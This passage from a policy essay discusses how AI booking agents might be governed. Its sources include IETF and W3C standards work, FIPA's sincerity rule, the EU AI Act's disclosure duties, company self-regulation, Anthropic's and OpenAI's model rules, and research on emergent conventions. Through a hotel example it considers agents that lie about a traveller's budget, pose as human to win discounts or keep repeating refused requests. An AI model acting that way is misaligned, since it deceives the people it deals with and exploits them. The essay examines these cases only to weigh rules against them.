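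People supported forming a group by three to one, but rejected its proposed scope by a slightly larger margin. Many of them may have wanted a place to do the work before they had agreed what the work was. Several critics wanted a smaller project, but they differed on what it should be. Brian Trammell suggested finding the minimum set of building blocks that agents need. Hardie wanted to focus on how context, such as the background to a task, passes between organisations. Stephen Farrell thought the group should probably drop the framework, wait for others to show that agents could pass permissions along safely, and then fill the gaps.

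The answers on implementation are more worrying for the IETF. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to build the protocols. The gap may be partly because some participants don't build software, but a standard has no effect until somebody uses it. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already manage sessions and context at scale, would rebuild them on something new from the IETF. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove sessions altogether. The chairs acknowledged in their slides that the IETF group could coordinate with both projects but not direct them.

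There were signs of cooperation, however. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter. Trammell suggested that the IETF could define the meaning of an identifier that A2A already uses to link related work. The contribution would be modest, but companies could adopt it without replacing what they have.

The draft charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security", and Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the whole subject. Bisht didn't expect the protocol to solve the deepfake problem, but wanted it to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls. Krishnan expected another IETF group to handle what an agent may do and how to communicate the policy. That group maintains OAuth, the standard that lets people give software limited access to their accounts. Naveed Ihsanullah saw a remaining gap, because login credentials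 expire but an audit is useful only if someone can later find out who was responsible for the agent. The participants discussed conduct mainly in terms of permissions and records. According to the minutes, nobody proposed a rule on bluffing, giving way or how often an agent may ask again.

### What has happened since

Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for the proposal, promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. It is unclear whether the IETF has since formed the working group. The agenda for a neighbouring proposal at the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, listed agentproto as related work but didn't give its status.

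That neighbouring proposal, AUDIT, is about tracing what agents do and who delegated the work to them, which is close to what Bisht had asked for. Its session was also a BoF. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and covered privacy, how auditing differs from ordinary logging, and uses by consumers and by companies setting up cloud services.

Flanagan reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme of the San Francisco meeting. In a joint session, the OAuth group and a group on software identity discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. The distinction matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job, since both may run the same software with different permissions. If the traveller's agent exceeds the budget, good records could help to show which agent did it and on whose authority, but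 someone would still have to decide what the agent ought to have done.

The IETF's slow pace is a disadvantage. Eight months after the Montreal meeting, participants were still arguing about the scope, whereas A2A went from publication to a stable version in 11 months. This isn't unusual for the IETF. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) found that the median time from a first draft to a published document rose from about 15 months in 2001 to more than three years in 2020. Working slowly can be worthwhile for a rule that will last for decades, but agents may already follow a different rule by the time the IETF finishes.

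### NIST, W3C, the ITU and China

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to speed up work on agent standards without writing them all itself. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February 2026, aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on agents' security and identity. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency asked for information about agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April on what holds back the use of AI in particular sectors. These activities gather evidence and set no rules for agents, though NIST promised that research and guidelines would follow.

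NIST also wants the initiative to strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies, and its stated goals include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier." Other countries may find it harder to see the resulting standards as neutral, even if NIST's technical work is good.

An AI Agent Protocol Community Group at the W3C, which writes web standards, was already meeting in autumn 2025 (*public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject*, 2025). Anyone can join a W3C community group, but its reports are not W3C standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose full members are governments, also works on AI standards. In Vienna, Arnaud Taddei urged the IETF to use the ITU's work rather than redefine identity and semantics, which he said others were already working on.

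Chinese companies are prominent in the open bodies as well as in the firms' own foundation. They employed five of the nine proponents of the IETF session, and the only open-source project that Krishnan listed as implementing the proposal came from Alibaba. The IETF can therefore offer Chinese and American engineers a place to work as individuals on the same text, which a US-led initiative would struggle to do.

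*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less duplication between the two organisations than people might expect with so many bodies involved. Many groups have narrow tasks, such as the IETF's work on crawler preferences and bot authentication. Narrow tasks help groups finish, but they also make it easy for each group to treat agents' conduct as somebody else's job.

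### What OSI's defeat shows

OSI's defeat by TCP/IP is the standard warning against letting a formal process fall behind working software. The International Organization for Standardization began work on OSI in 1977 and published its overall model in 1984. The research network that preceded the internet had already switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Governments tried to help OSI catch up. From 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for OSI when buying new network systems, but it dropped the requirement in 1995 after most users had chosen TCP/IP.

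OSI's defeat doesn't count against all open standards bodies, because the IETF was on the winning side. Some of the IETF's present rules came out of that contest. In 1992 the Internet Architecture Board proposed using an OSI protocol to deal with a coming shortage of internet addresses. Many IETF participants were furious that a small board had tried to decide this for them. At the next meeting, the computer scientist David Clark summed up the IETF's approach as "rough consensus and running code". The reforms that followed took the power to approve standards away from the board and introduced the randomly drawn nominating committee.

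For agents, though, the IETF is now in the position OSI was in, because MCP and A2A are already running and the IETF's protocol isn't. The comparison isn't exact. Universities got TCP/IP free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, so cost may have mattered as much as timing. The IETF's proponents also want to add a layer beneath MCP and A2A to support them, while OSI was meant to replace TCP/IP.

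X.509, a digital certificate format that formed part of OSI's directory standards, also did very well. It supplied something TCP/IP lacked, and now helps to secure ordinary web connections, including those that carry A2A messages. This supports Farrell's advice to look for gaps, and rules of conduct are a large gap in the firms' protocols.

But the OSI contest is weak evidence of whether a standards body could get companies to follow such rules. It was mainly about how to move data between computers, where everyone gains from using the same method. TCP did acquire a rule that senders should slow down when the network is congested, but the rule played little part in the choice between TCP/IP and OSI.

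### FIPA's rule against insincerity

A closer precedent for rules of conduct is the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that companies and researchers set up in 1996. It published an agent communication language only a year later. The language eventually had 22 message types, including "request", "propose", "refuse" and "inform". FIPA defined each type partly by what the sender must believe or intend, so choosing a message type also committed the sender to a standard of conduct.

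For agent *i* to inform agent *j* of a statement φ, FIPA required this condition to hold:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The sender must believe the statement φ (Bᵢφ). It must not believe that the receiver already has a view on φ, whether a belief that φ is true or false (Bifⱼφ) or an uncertain leaning either way (Uifⱼφ). The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ (Bⱼφ). FIPA didn't require the receiver to do so, since that depends on how much it trusts the sender.

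Suppose a traveller will pay up to €200, but the traveller's agent informs the hotel's agent that the limit is €150. This message is valid under A2A but breaks the standard under FIPA's definition, because the agent doesn't believe what it has asserted. FIPA thus answered one of the questions about conduct that today's protocols leave open.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that nobody could test whether an agent complied. Makers build their agents differently, and outsiders can't see inside them. The hotel can read the message about the €150 limit but not the belief behind it. Even a maker that wanted to comply might have trouble, because its agent might not contain anything that corresponds to a belief in FIPA's logic. This is a serious problem for agents built on language models, which don't store a list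 of statements they treat as true.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If the hotel's agent promises to hold the courtyard room until six o'clock, it takes on a commitment to the traveller's agent. If it sells the room to someone else at five, it has broken that commitment, whatever it believed when it made the promise. The traveller's agent may not find out immediately, but the booking records can show whether the commitment was broken.

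Commitments work less well for the bluff. The traveller's agent could be publicly committed to the truth of its statement about the €150 limit, but the real limit would still be private. The hotel might learn of the lie if the agent later paid €190, though the traveller could have raised the limit in the meantime. Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether someone lied, and they deal with it by demanding documents and questioning witnesses. An authority with access to the agent's instructions and logs might enforce a rule against bluffing in the same way, but a standards body has no power to demand them.

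FIPA's language never became common on the open internet. Singh's objection may have contributed, but there were also few autonomous agents from different companies that needed to deal with one another. JADE, the best-known toolkit for building FIPA agents, helped programmers send correctly structured messages but left it to them to follow the rule on belief. JADE's use therefore shows that people would adopt FIPA's format, but it is very little evidence of whether they would have accepted FIPA's standard of honesty.

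FIPA also wrote rules that outsiders could check. In its procedure for inviting bids, one agent asks for proposals by a deadline, others bid or refuse, and the first accepts or rejects the bids. Each step is a visible message, so participants can tell when an agent has broken the sequence without knowing what any agent believes. A standards body could specify a one-hour wait after a refusal in the same way. The hotel could check compliance from its own log, as long as it could recognise a returning agent.

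## The case for binding rules from governments

A standards body cannot penalize the company that built an agent, even if a hotel has a log showing that the agent asked again ten minutes after a refusal. A government can fine the company, order its product off the market or let the hotel sue. Supporters of binding rules think this power matters most when each firm gains by breaking a rule that it wants the others to keep, as with flooding, and when a rule protects people who have little say at the AAIF or the IETF, such as a receptionist who answers an agent's call.

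Firms sometimes write rules that protect outsiders because they fear bad publicity or want to reassure customers. But a company that hasn't joined a foundation can ignore those rules, and may win business by doing so. A law applies to that company too. This argument is weak for rules that only coordinate agents, such as the reconnection rule.

### Three ways to make an agent identify itself

Suppose a government wants every agent to say that it is an AI and whom it acts for. It could order this directly, rely on a technical standard, or change who is liable when an agent conceals something.

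A direct command states the rule in law and penalises anyone who breaks it. Since July 2019, California has banned using bots to mislead people online about their artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A command binds everybody, but legislators have to foresee the situations that matter. California's law doesn't cover a bot that deceives another bot, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose whom a bot acts for.

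With a standard, the law sets a general aim and engineers work out the details. The law might require agents to make their identity clear, and a standard might then specify a signed field for the principal's name. The EU gives companies a reason to follow such standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a product that complies with an officially listed "harmonised" standard has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. A company can comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its product meets the law's requirements. Standards suit agents well in one respect, because the hotel's software would know where to look for the name.

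Under liability rules, firms choose their own conventions but pay for the consequences. In common-law countries, a human agent who signs a contract without revealing that they represent someone else is normally bound by it personally, but can avoid this by naming the principal. Software can't be a party to a contract, but a law could make the company that supplies the agent liable in the same way, giving it a good reason to make disclosure the default.

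Deception by agents is hard to deter through liability because many of the losses are small and hard to prove. Suppose a hotel gives human callers a €10 discount, and an agent gets it by posing as a human. If the hotel can prove one case in 20 and recovers only its €10, each deception earns the agent's side €10 and costs it an average of €0.50. A court would have to award more than €200 per proven case to make the deception unprofitable. The hotel also has to know whom to sue, which an unidentified agent conceals. Liability therefore probably works better as a support for other rules of conduct, once agents have to identify themselves.

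European law offers limited help. The Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a traveller who lost a room and nothing else couldn't use it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of agents

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most complete attempt at binding rules so far. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

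Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. According to the guidelines, such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with a person, the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with one. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a machine-readable mark that the person can't see.

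The article requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty to name the principal comes from the guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A company that refused to name its customers might turn out to be within the law.

The rule also mostly doesn't apply when no person is involved. The guidelines exclude calls between AI systems, including agents, whose outputs are not meant to reach a human. The traveller's agent must identify itself if it phones the hotel's receptionist, but probably not if it settles the booking by messaging the hotel's agent. This is less clear if the hotel's agent consults a night manager, since the guidelines cover some chains of agents that end with a person. A cautious provider might build an agent that always identifies itself, which is simpler than predicting who is at the other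 end. Even then, the hotel's software might not be able to read the disclosure. The guidelines mention the EU's digital identity wallets as a way to verify an agent's identity and authority, but don't require their use.

A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). At €10 a booking, a €15 million fine would cancel the gain from 1.5 million deceptive calls. The European Commission's AI Office supervises an agent whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others, so two agents dealing with each other over the same room could have different regulators.

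These are the main duties that bear on agents and the dates from which they apply:

| Rule | Applies from | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | An agent must not manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Makers of the most powerful models must assess risks that include use in agents |
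| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Covers agents that deal directly with people |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Covers text, images, audio and video that an agent generates |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 | Include human oversight, logging and robustness |
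| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Cover AI that serves as a safety component, for example |

The high-risk duties, the most demanding in the EU AI Act, don't yet apply to any agent, but they may eventually apply to more agents than their makers expect. The AAIF stresses in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* that an agent's risk depends on its job, so a document summariser can become high-risk when somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its documents and contracts.

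The EU has also used codes of practice, which are voluntary but make it easier for companies to show that they comply. In June 2026 the Commission published one on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It doesn't cover Article 50(1), so the provider of a booking agent can rely only on the guidelines. An earlier code, from July 2025, covers general-purpose models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that its list of possible safeguards includes ways of identifying agents and protocols for communication, but that it doesn't require providers to adopt any of them. Its 24 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

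### Why the standards ran late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write harmonised standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee drafts each standard and puts it out for comment. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act, and the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards are for high-risk systems, and none of the ten areas covers how one agent should treat another.

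The work fell well behind schedule. A post in Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. The committee would address any remaining comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

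CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system a provider should maintain, meaning how the company runs itself. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October.

By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the high-risk rules to the dates in the table. According to the regulation, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The regulation also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images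 of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Article 50(1) did not depend on a harmonised standard, and it took effect on time. Regulating directly was therefore quicker than regulating through standards, but it left companies with less technical guidance.

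### What the Act misses

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats AI as a product whose purpose and risks are known when it goes on sale. An agent's risks depend more on the tools and permissions it later receives. Classifying even ordinary AI by purpose is difficult, and they cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses.

They also find gaps in responsibility between companies. The provider of a high-risk agent must design it so that a person can stop it, but the business that uses the agent has no clear duty to put the provider's more complex oversight measures in place. The makers of the tools an agent uses, such as a booking database, often fall outside the Act's categories. When several agents interact, no single company has the information to work out what went wrong. If the hotel's agent promises the courtyard room twice, the cause might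 lie in either traveller's agent, the hotel's agent or the database that connects them. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office could start by pooling the information companies must already report.

Their analysis mostly concerns high-risk agents built on the most powerful models, so some of it doesn't apply to an ordinary booking. But their point about interacting agents does apply, and it raises a more fundamental problem than the delays. The EU can hire staff and finish standards, but it would have to extend the Act to regulate how two agents must behave toward each other.

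### The companies' offer to the G7

The leading AI companies have themselves asked governments for common standards. On 17 June 2026, their chief executives had lunch with the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies at Évian in France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body working closely with other democracies. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for US leadership, that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing, and that the meeting produced no binding commitments. According to PYMNTS, the proposal focused on access to the most powerful models and on threats such as bioterrorism, and it excluded China.

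Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends changing the offer so that governments and civil society help write the standards and companies have to follow them, because "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." The US think tank cites two precedents from finance. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering can be blacklisted, and national regulators enforce the capital requirements that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes for banks. Brookings dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers set it up in 1974, and only its Basel III rules followed the crisis. The example still supports the argument, because the committee has no legal power of its own and its rules work because governments adopt them.

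Brookings names MCP and A2A as examples of technical standards that seldom deal with effects on people. The "behavioral standards" it wants would cover how AI companies treat competitors and customers, such as whether app developers can connect to their models, but not necessarily what an agent may say to a hotel.

Since then, the companies have moved away from enforceable rules. In July, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers, Axios reported (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Altman and Amodei also published plans that month. Constantin found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role (*AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). By late September, after seeking federal oversight, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning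 their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Information reports that the authority would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

This leaves out the main reason FINRA's rules bind anyone. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Those brokers can't escape the rules by resigning and carrying on in business, but an AI company could leave the new authority at any time, unless a government later made membership compulsory.

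### The United States, China and Singapore

The United States has no general federal law on how agents should behave. Federal work on agent standards, such as NIST's initiative, is voluntary, and states have passed most of the binding rules, including California's bot law. California and New York also have newer laws on the most powerful AI, but these apply to large developers, so they may not cover a small company's agent, however capable it is. The federal government has acted more forcefully to control who can have the models. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by withdrawing both worldwide.

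China relies more on direct commands. Since January 2023, its rules on synthetic content have required a conspicuous label on services that imitate a person in conversation if they might mislead the public. Further rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden machine-readable ones on AI-generated content. These rules come closer than California's law to a general duty for an AI to identify itself, but they too protect the public and don't settle how one company's agent should treat another's. On the day of the G7 lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global organisation on AI that any country could join, as an alternative to the US-led body.

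In January 2026, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, make named people accountable for it, add technical controls, and tell users what it can do. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, so in effect Singapore relies on existing liability and explains how a careful company would avoid it. A small country can revise such guidance quickly, and companies can follow it without redesigning their products for one market. But the guidance gives a hotel little protection against a foreign company that ignores it.

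### Objections and replies

Governments are slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years later, whereas A2A had a stable version within a year. Defenders of legislation can reply that broad language lasts longer than technical detail. The EU drafted Article 50(1) before agents were in wide use, and the Commission later applied it to them through guidelines. But guidelines can't add a duty that the law doesn't contain.

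Critics also worry that the companies will capture the process. Gardhouse and colleagues report that industry supplies most of the members of the European standards committee, and that people raised concerns about privileged access for several US companies when the 2025 code was nearly finished. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. But moving the work back to the companies would hardly reduce their influence. Public funding can help, and the Commission says that one programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. It would also help if legislators decided who benefits, such as who gets the courtyard room, and left the committee to decide how an agent should express its claim.

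Another objection is that national rules will conflict. An agent from a Singaporean company may book a French hotel for an American traveller. At the G7, Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". How serious the conflict is depends on the rule. If one country requires an agent to say that it is an AI and another doesn't, an agent that always says so complies with both. Rules about naming the principal are harder to reconcile, because a country with strict privacy law might forbid what another requires. Rules about who gives way are harder still. If France favoured the earliest request and the United States the longest stay, no agent could follow both for the same room. Governments would then need a treaty or a rule about whose law applies, as they have for ships and aircraft.

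The objection about knowledge is the hardest to answer. Regulators have to understand agents well enough to write sensible rules and notice when companies break them. The EU AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, and only two of its six units deal with enforcing rules on agents. Gardhouse and colleagues put the Office's base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000, and AI companies' European offices commonly pay $241,000 to $422,000. Enforcement of the EU AI Act falls almost entirely on understaffed regulators because the Act doesn't let individuals sue over a breach, although they can complain to the authorities or use other laws.

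Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way round the shortage of expertise in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would decide what result it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better methods and could pay for expertise. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

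The government's identification rule might require that people can find out who is behind an agent in at least 999 of every 1,000 calls. One private regulator might make test calls, and another might inspect companies' logs. The government would then need only enough expertise to measure the result, which is a much smaller job than supervising every agent.

The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of a regulator losing its licence to prevent this, so the government must be able to spot a lenient regulator before much harm occurs. That seems feasible for disclosure, where officials could make their own test calls. Lenient regulation of bluffing would be much harder to spot,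 since officials would rarely know an agent's real budget.

Competition between regulators could produce better ways to check whether agents identify themselves. But it couldn't settle which agent gives way to another, because different regulators might choose different rules. The government would have to choose that rule itself or appoint a single body to do it.

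## The case for letting conventions emerge

A government, company or standards body that chose today between favouring the earliest request and favouring the longest stay would mostly be guessing, because agents from rival firms haven't dealt with one another for long enough to show which rule works better. People who would rather let conventions emerge argue from this ignorance. If one hotel chain lets an agent hold a room for ten minutes and another allows an hour, both chains will learn something from the results that a committee could not have worked out beforehand. A bad rule will also hurt only one chain's customers.

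Many human conventions arose without an author, including some about who gives way. Robert Sugden describes a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast where people gathered driftwood. Whoever first reached a stretch of shore after high tide could take what they liked. They could also pile wood above the tide line and collect it later, as long as they put two stones on top. If the pile was still there after two more high tides, the claim lapsed. These rules covered how to make, keep and lose a claim, and no authority had written them. But the villagers knew one another, and would probably have found out who had moved the stones.

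### The rules each developer already has

AI developers are already experimenting with conventions for agents, because each decides how its own models should treat everyone else's. Anthropic sets out its rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses in training. The document divides the parties Claude meets into principals, whose instructions carry weight, and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. A rival's agent normally falls outside this group, and the document gives the example of an agent that negotiates with Claude on behalf of a different person.

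Under Claude's constitution, Claude should be courteous to an AI agent it isn't working for if that agent is courteous too. It doesn't have to follow the agent's instructions, and it can become suspicious if the agent turns out to be adversarial. When Claude negotiates against a human, it should be honest and considerate without representing that person's interests, and Askell and colleagues want it to apply the same core values when the other party is an AI. Claude should also basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with.

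OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. It centres on a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a way to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a user can override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. A rival's agent has no place in the chain unless it is the user. The version from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) gave no authority, by default, to instructions in quoted text, attachments or tool outputs.

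The two companies give the same answer to one of the questions in the hotel example. If the hotel's agent replies that the traveller must first cancel all other reservations, an agent that follows either company's document should treat this as information about what the hotel wants and check it against the traveller's wishes. The two competitors appear to have settled on this rule without negotiating it, which is good evidence that conventions can emerge. But this was an easy case, because each company protects its own customers by adopting the rule, whatever the other does.

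They are more likely to clash over bluffing. If the traveller with a €200 limit wants the agent to claim a limit of €150, an agent that follows Anthropic's constitution can keep the real limit private but shouldn't state the false one. In OpenAI's 2025 version, the rule against lying was mainly about misleading the user, and the user could override it, so an agent following it might well have made the false claim. The new version is harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises its honesty principle as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which could forbid the bluff. But the new version also has a default of following relevant social norms, which could permit the bluff in trades where everyone expects a buyer to understate the budget.

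Agents could also clash over persistence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among the document's five values. If a traveller tells an OpenAI-based agent to keep asking a hotel for the courtyard room until it comes free, the agent could reasonably see its twentieth request as loyal service. The hotel's Claude-based agent could just as reasonably take that request as a sign of bad faith and stop cooperating. The passages on other agents in Anthropic's constitution don't specify how many requests are too many.

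The two agents might also disagree about harm to other guests. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the fixed level to one that users can override, though the change may make little practical difference. A traveller could perhaps tell an OpenAI-based agent to hold rooms at five hotels while deciding between them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, so a Claude-based agent might object to keeping four rooms from other guests. If two agents want the same room, neither company's general principles determine which one should get it.

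An agent that follows a convention has to predict what the other side will do, which is hard when the other side relies on judgement. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but concede that judgement is less predictable. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as closer to a set of rules for action, and thinks its contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown. Businesses that build on Claude can also change many of its defaults, so two hotels' agents may behave differently even when both run on the same model.

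Both documents describe what the companies intend, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), and Anthropic says much the same about Claude.

Supporters of emergence can answer that the disagreements are useful. Companies can revise these documents far faster than a legislature can amend a law, and Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to copy without permission. A good rule could therefore spread by imitation, as robots.txt did among web crawlers. OpenAI's default of following social norms would help sustain an existing convention, though it can't create the first one.

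But imitation spreads whatever behaviour customers reward. A traveller will tend to keep the agent that gets the courtyard room at a low price, and may never learn how it did so. If bluffing works, agents that bluff will gain customers and leave hotels and more honest travellers worse off. Early variety is a useful experiment only if somebody measures the effects on everyone involved, and a company that competes for travellers has little reason to measure the effects on hotels.

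### Why a population can settle on the poorer rule

Even when everybody would prefer the same convention, trial and error may not lead to it. The economist H. Peyton Young showed why in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993).

Suppose two agents have dealt with a booking before. Each can either work from a signed summary of what was agreed or check everything itself. If both use the summary, the job is quick and each gets 3 points. If only one uses it, that agent gets 0 because the other won't accept its version. An agent that checks everything gets 2 whatever the other does.

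| | Hotel's agent trusts | Hotel's agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller's agent trusts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Traveller's agent checks** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If a share *p* of the other agents trust summaries, an agent that trusts gets 3*p* on average, and one that checks gets 2. Trusting is therefore better only when more than two thirds of the others trust. Either practice can be a convention, because no agent gains by being the only one to depart from it. But every agent is better off when all of them trust, since each then gets 3 instead of 2.

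In Young's model, agents meet at random and know only a sample of what others did recently. Each one picks the action that would do best against its sample, but occasionally picks a different one by mistake. Each choice is added to the record that later agents sample, so a run of mistakes can spread.

With a sample of ten, four mistakes are enough to change an agent's mind if everyone has been trusting, because six out of ten is less than two thirds. If everyone has been checking, the agent needs to see seven others trust by mistake before it trusts too. If agents err independently one time in a hundred, the chance of four mistakes in a row is one in 100 million, and the chance of seven is one in 100 trillion. This count is rough because it ignores the different ways mistakes can fall into a sample, but it shows how much more likely the switch to checking is. Young proved that in games like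 this one, as mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention that takes more mistakes to dislodge. Here that convention is checking, which gives everyone 2 instead of the 3 they could get by trusting.

The result describes the very long run, which for people might be centuries. Agents could get there sooner, because at a million dealings a day, a run of four mistakes would come up about once every hundred days. Agents that share a model are also unlikely to make mistakes independently. A faulty update could make thousands of them reject valid summaries on the same afternoon, which might be enough to end the trust.

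In Young's model, the convention that emerges depends on the payoffs, so emergence doesn't always favour the poorer rule. Suppose a guarantee fund paid 1.5 to any agent that trusted and wasn't trusted in return. Trusting would then be worth 3*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds 2 when *p* is greater than one third. It would now take seven mistakes to leave trust and only four to reach it, so the population would drift towards the better convention without anyone requiring it. Somebody would still have to set up the fund and decide which claims to pay. A liability rule could have a similar effect, which suggests that governments can influence which convention emerges without writing it.

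### Conventions that appeared in the laboratory

Young's agents follow a simple formula. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would form conventions too.

The experiment used the naming game, which researchers had earlier used to study how groups of people come to share a word. Each round pairs two agents at random, and each picks a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match; otherwise, both lose points and see what the other chose. The agents then meet new partners, remembering only their own last few encounters. The researchers didn't tell them that they belonged to a larger group.

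The team ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in populations of 24 to 200 agents. At first, agents used several different names and partners often failed to match. Then one name became more common than the others, and the whole population adopted it. This happened with all four models, although no agent could see the whole group and none was in charge.

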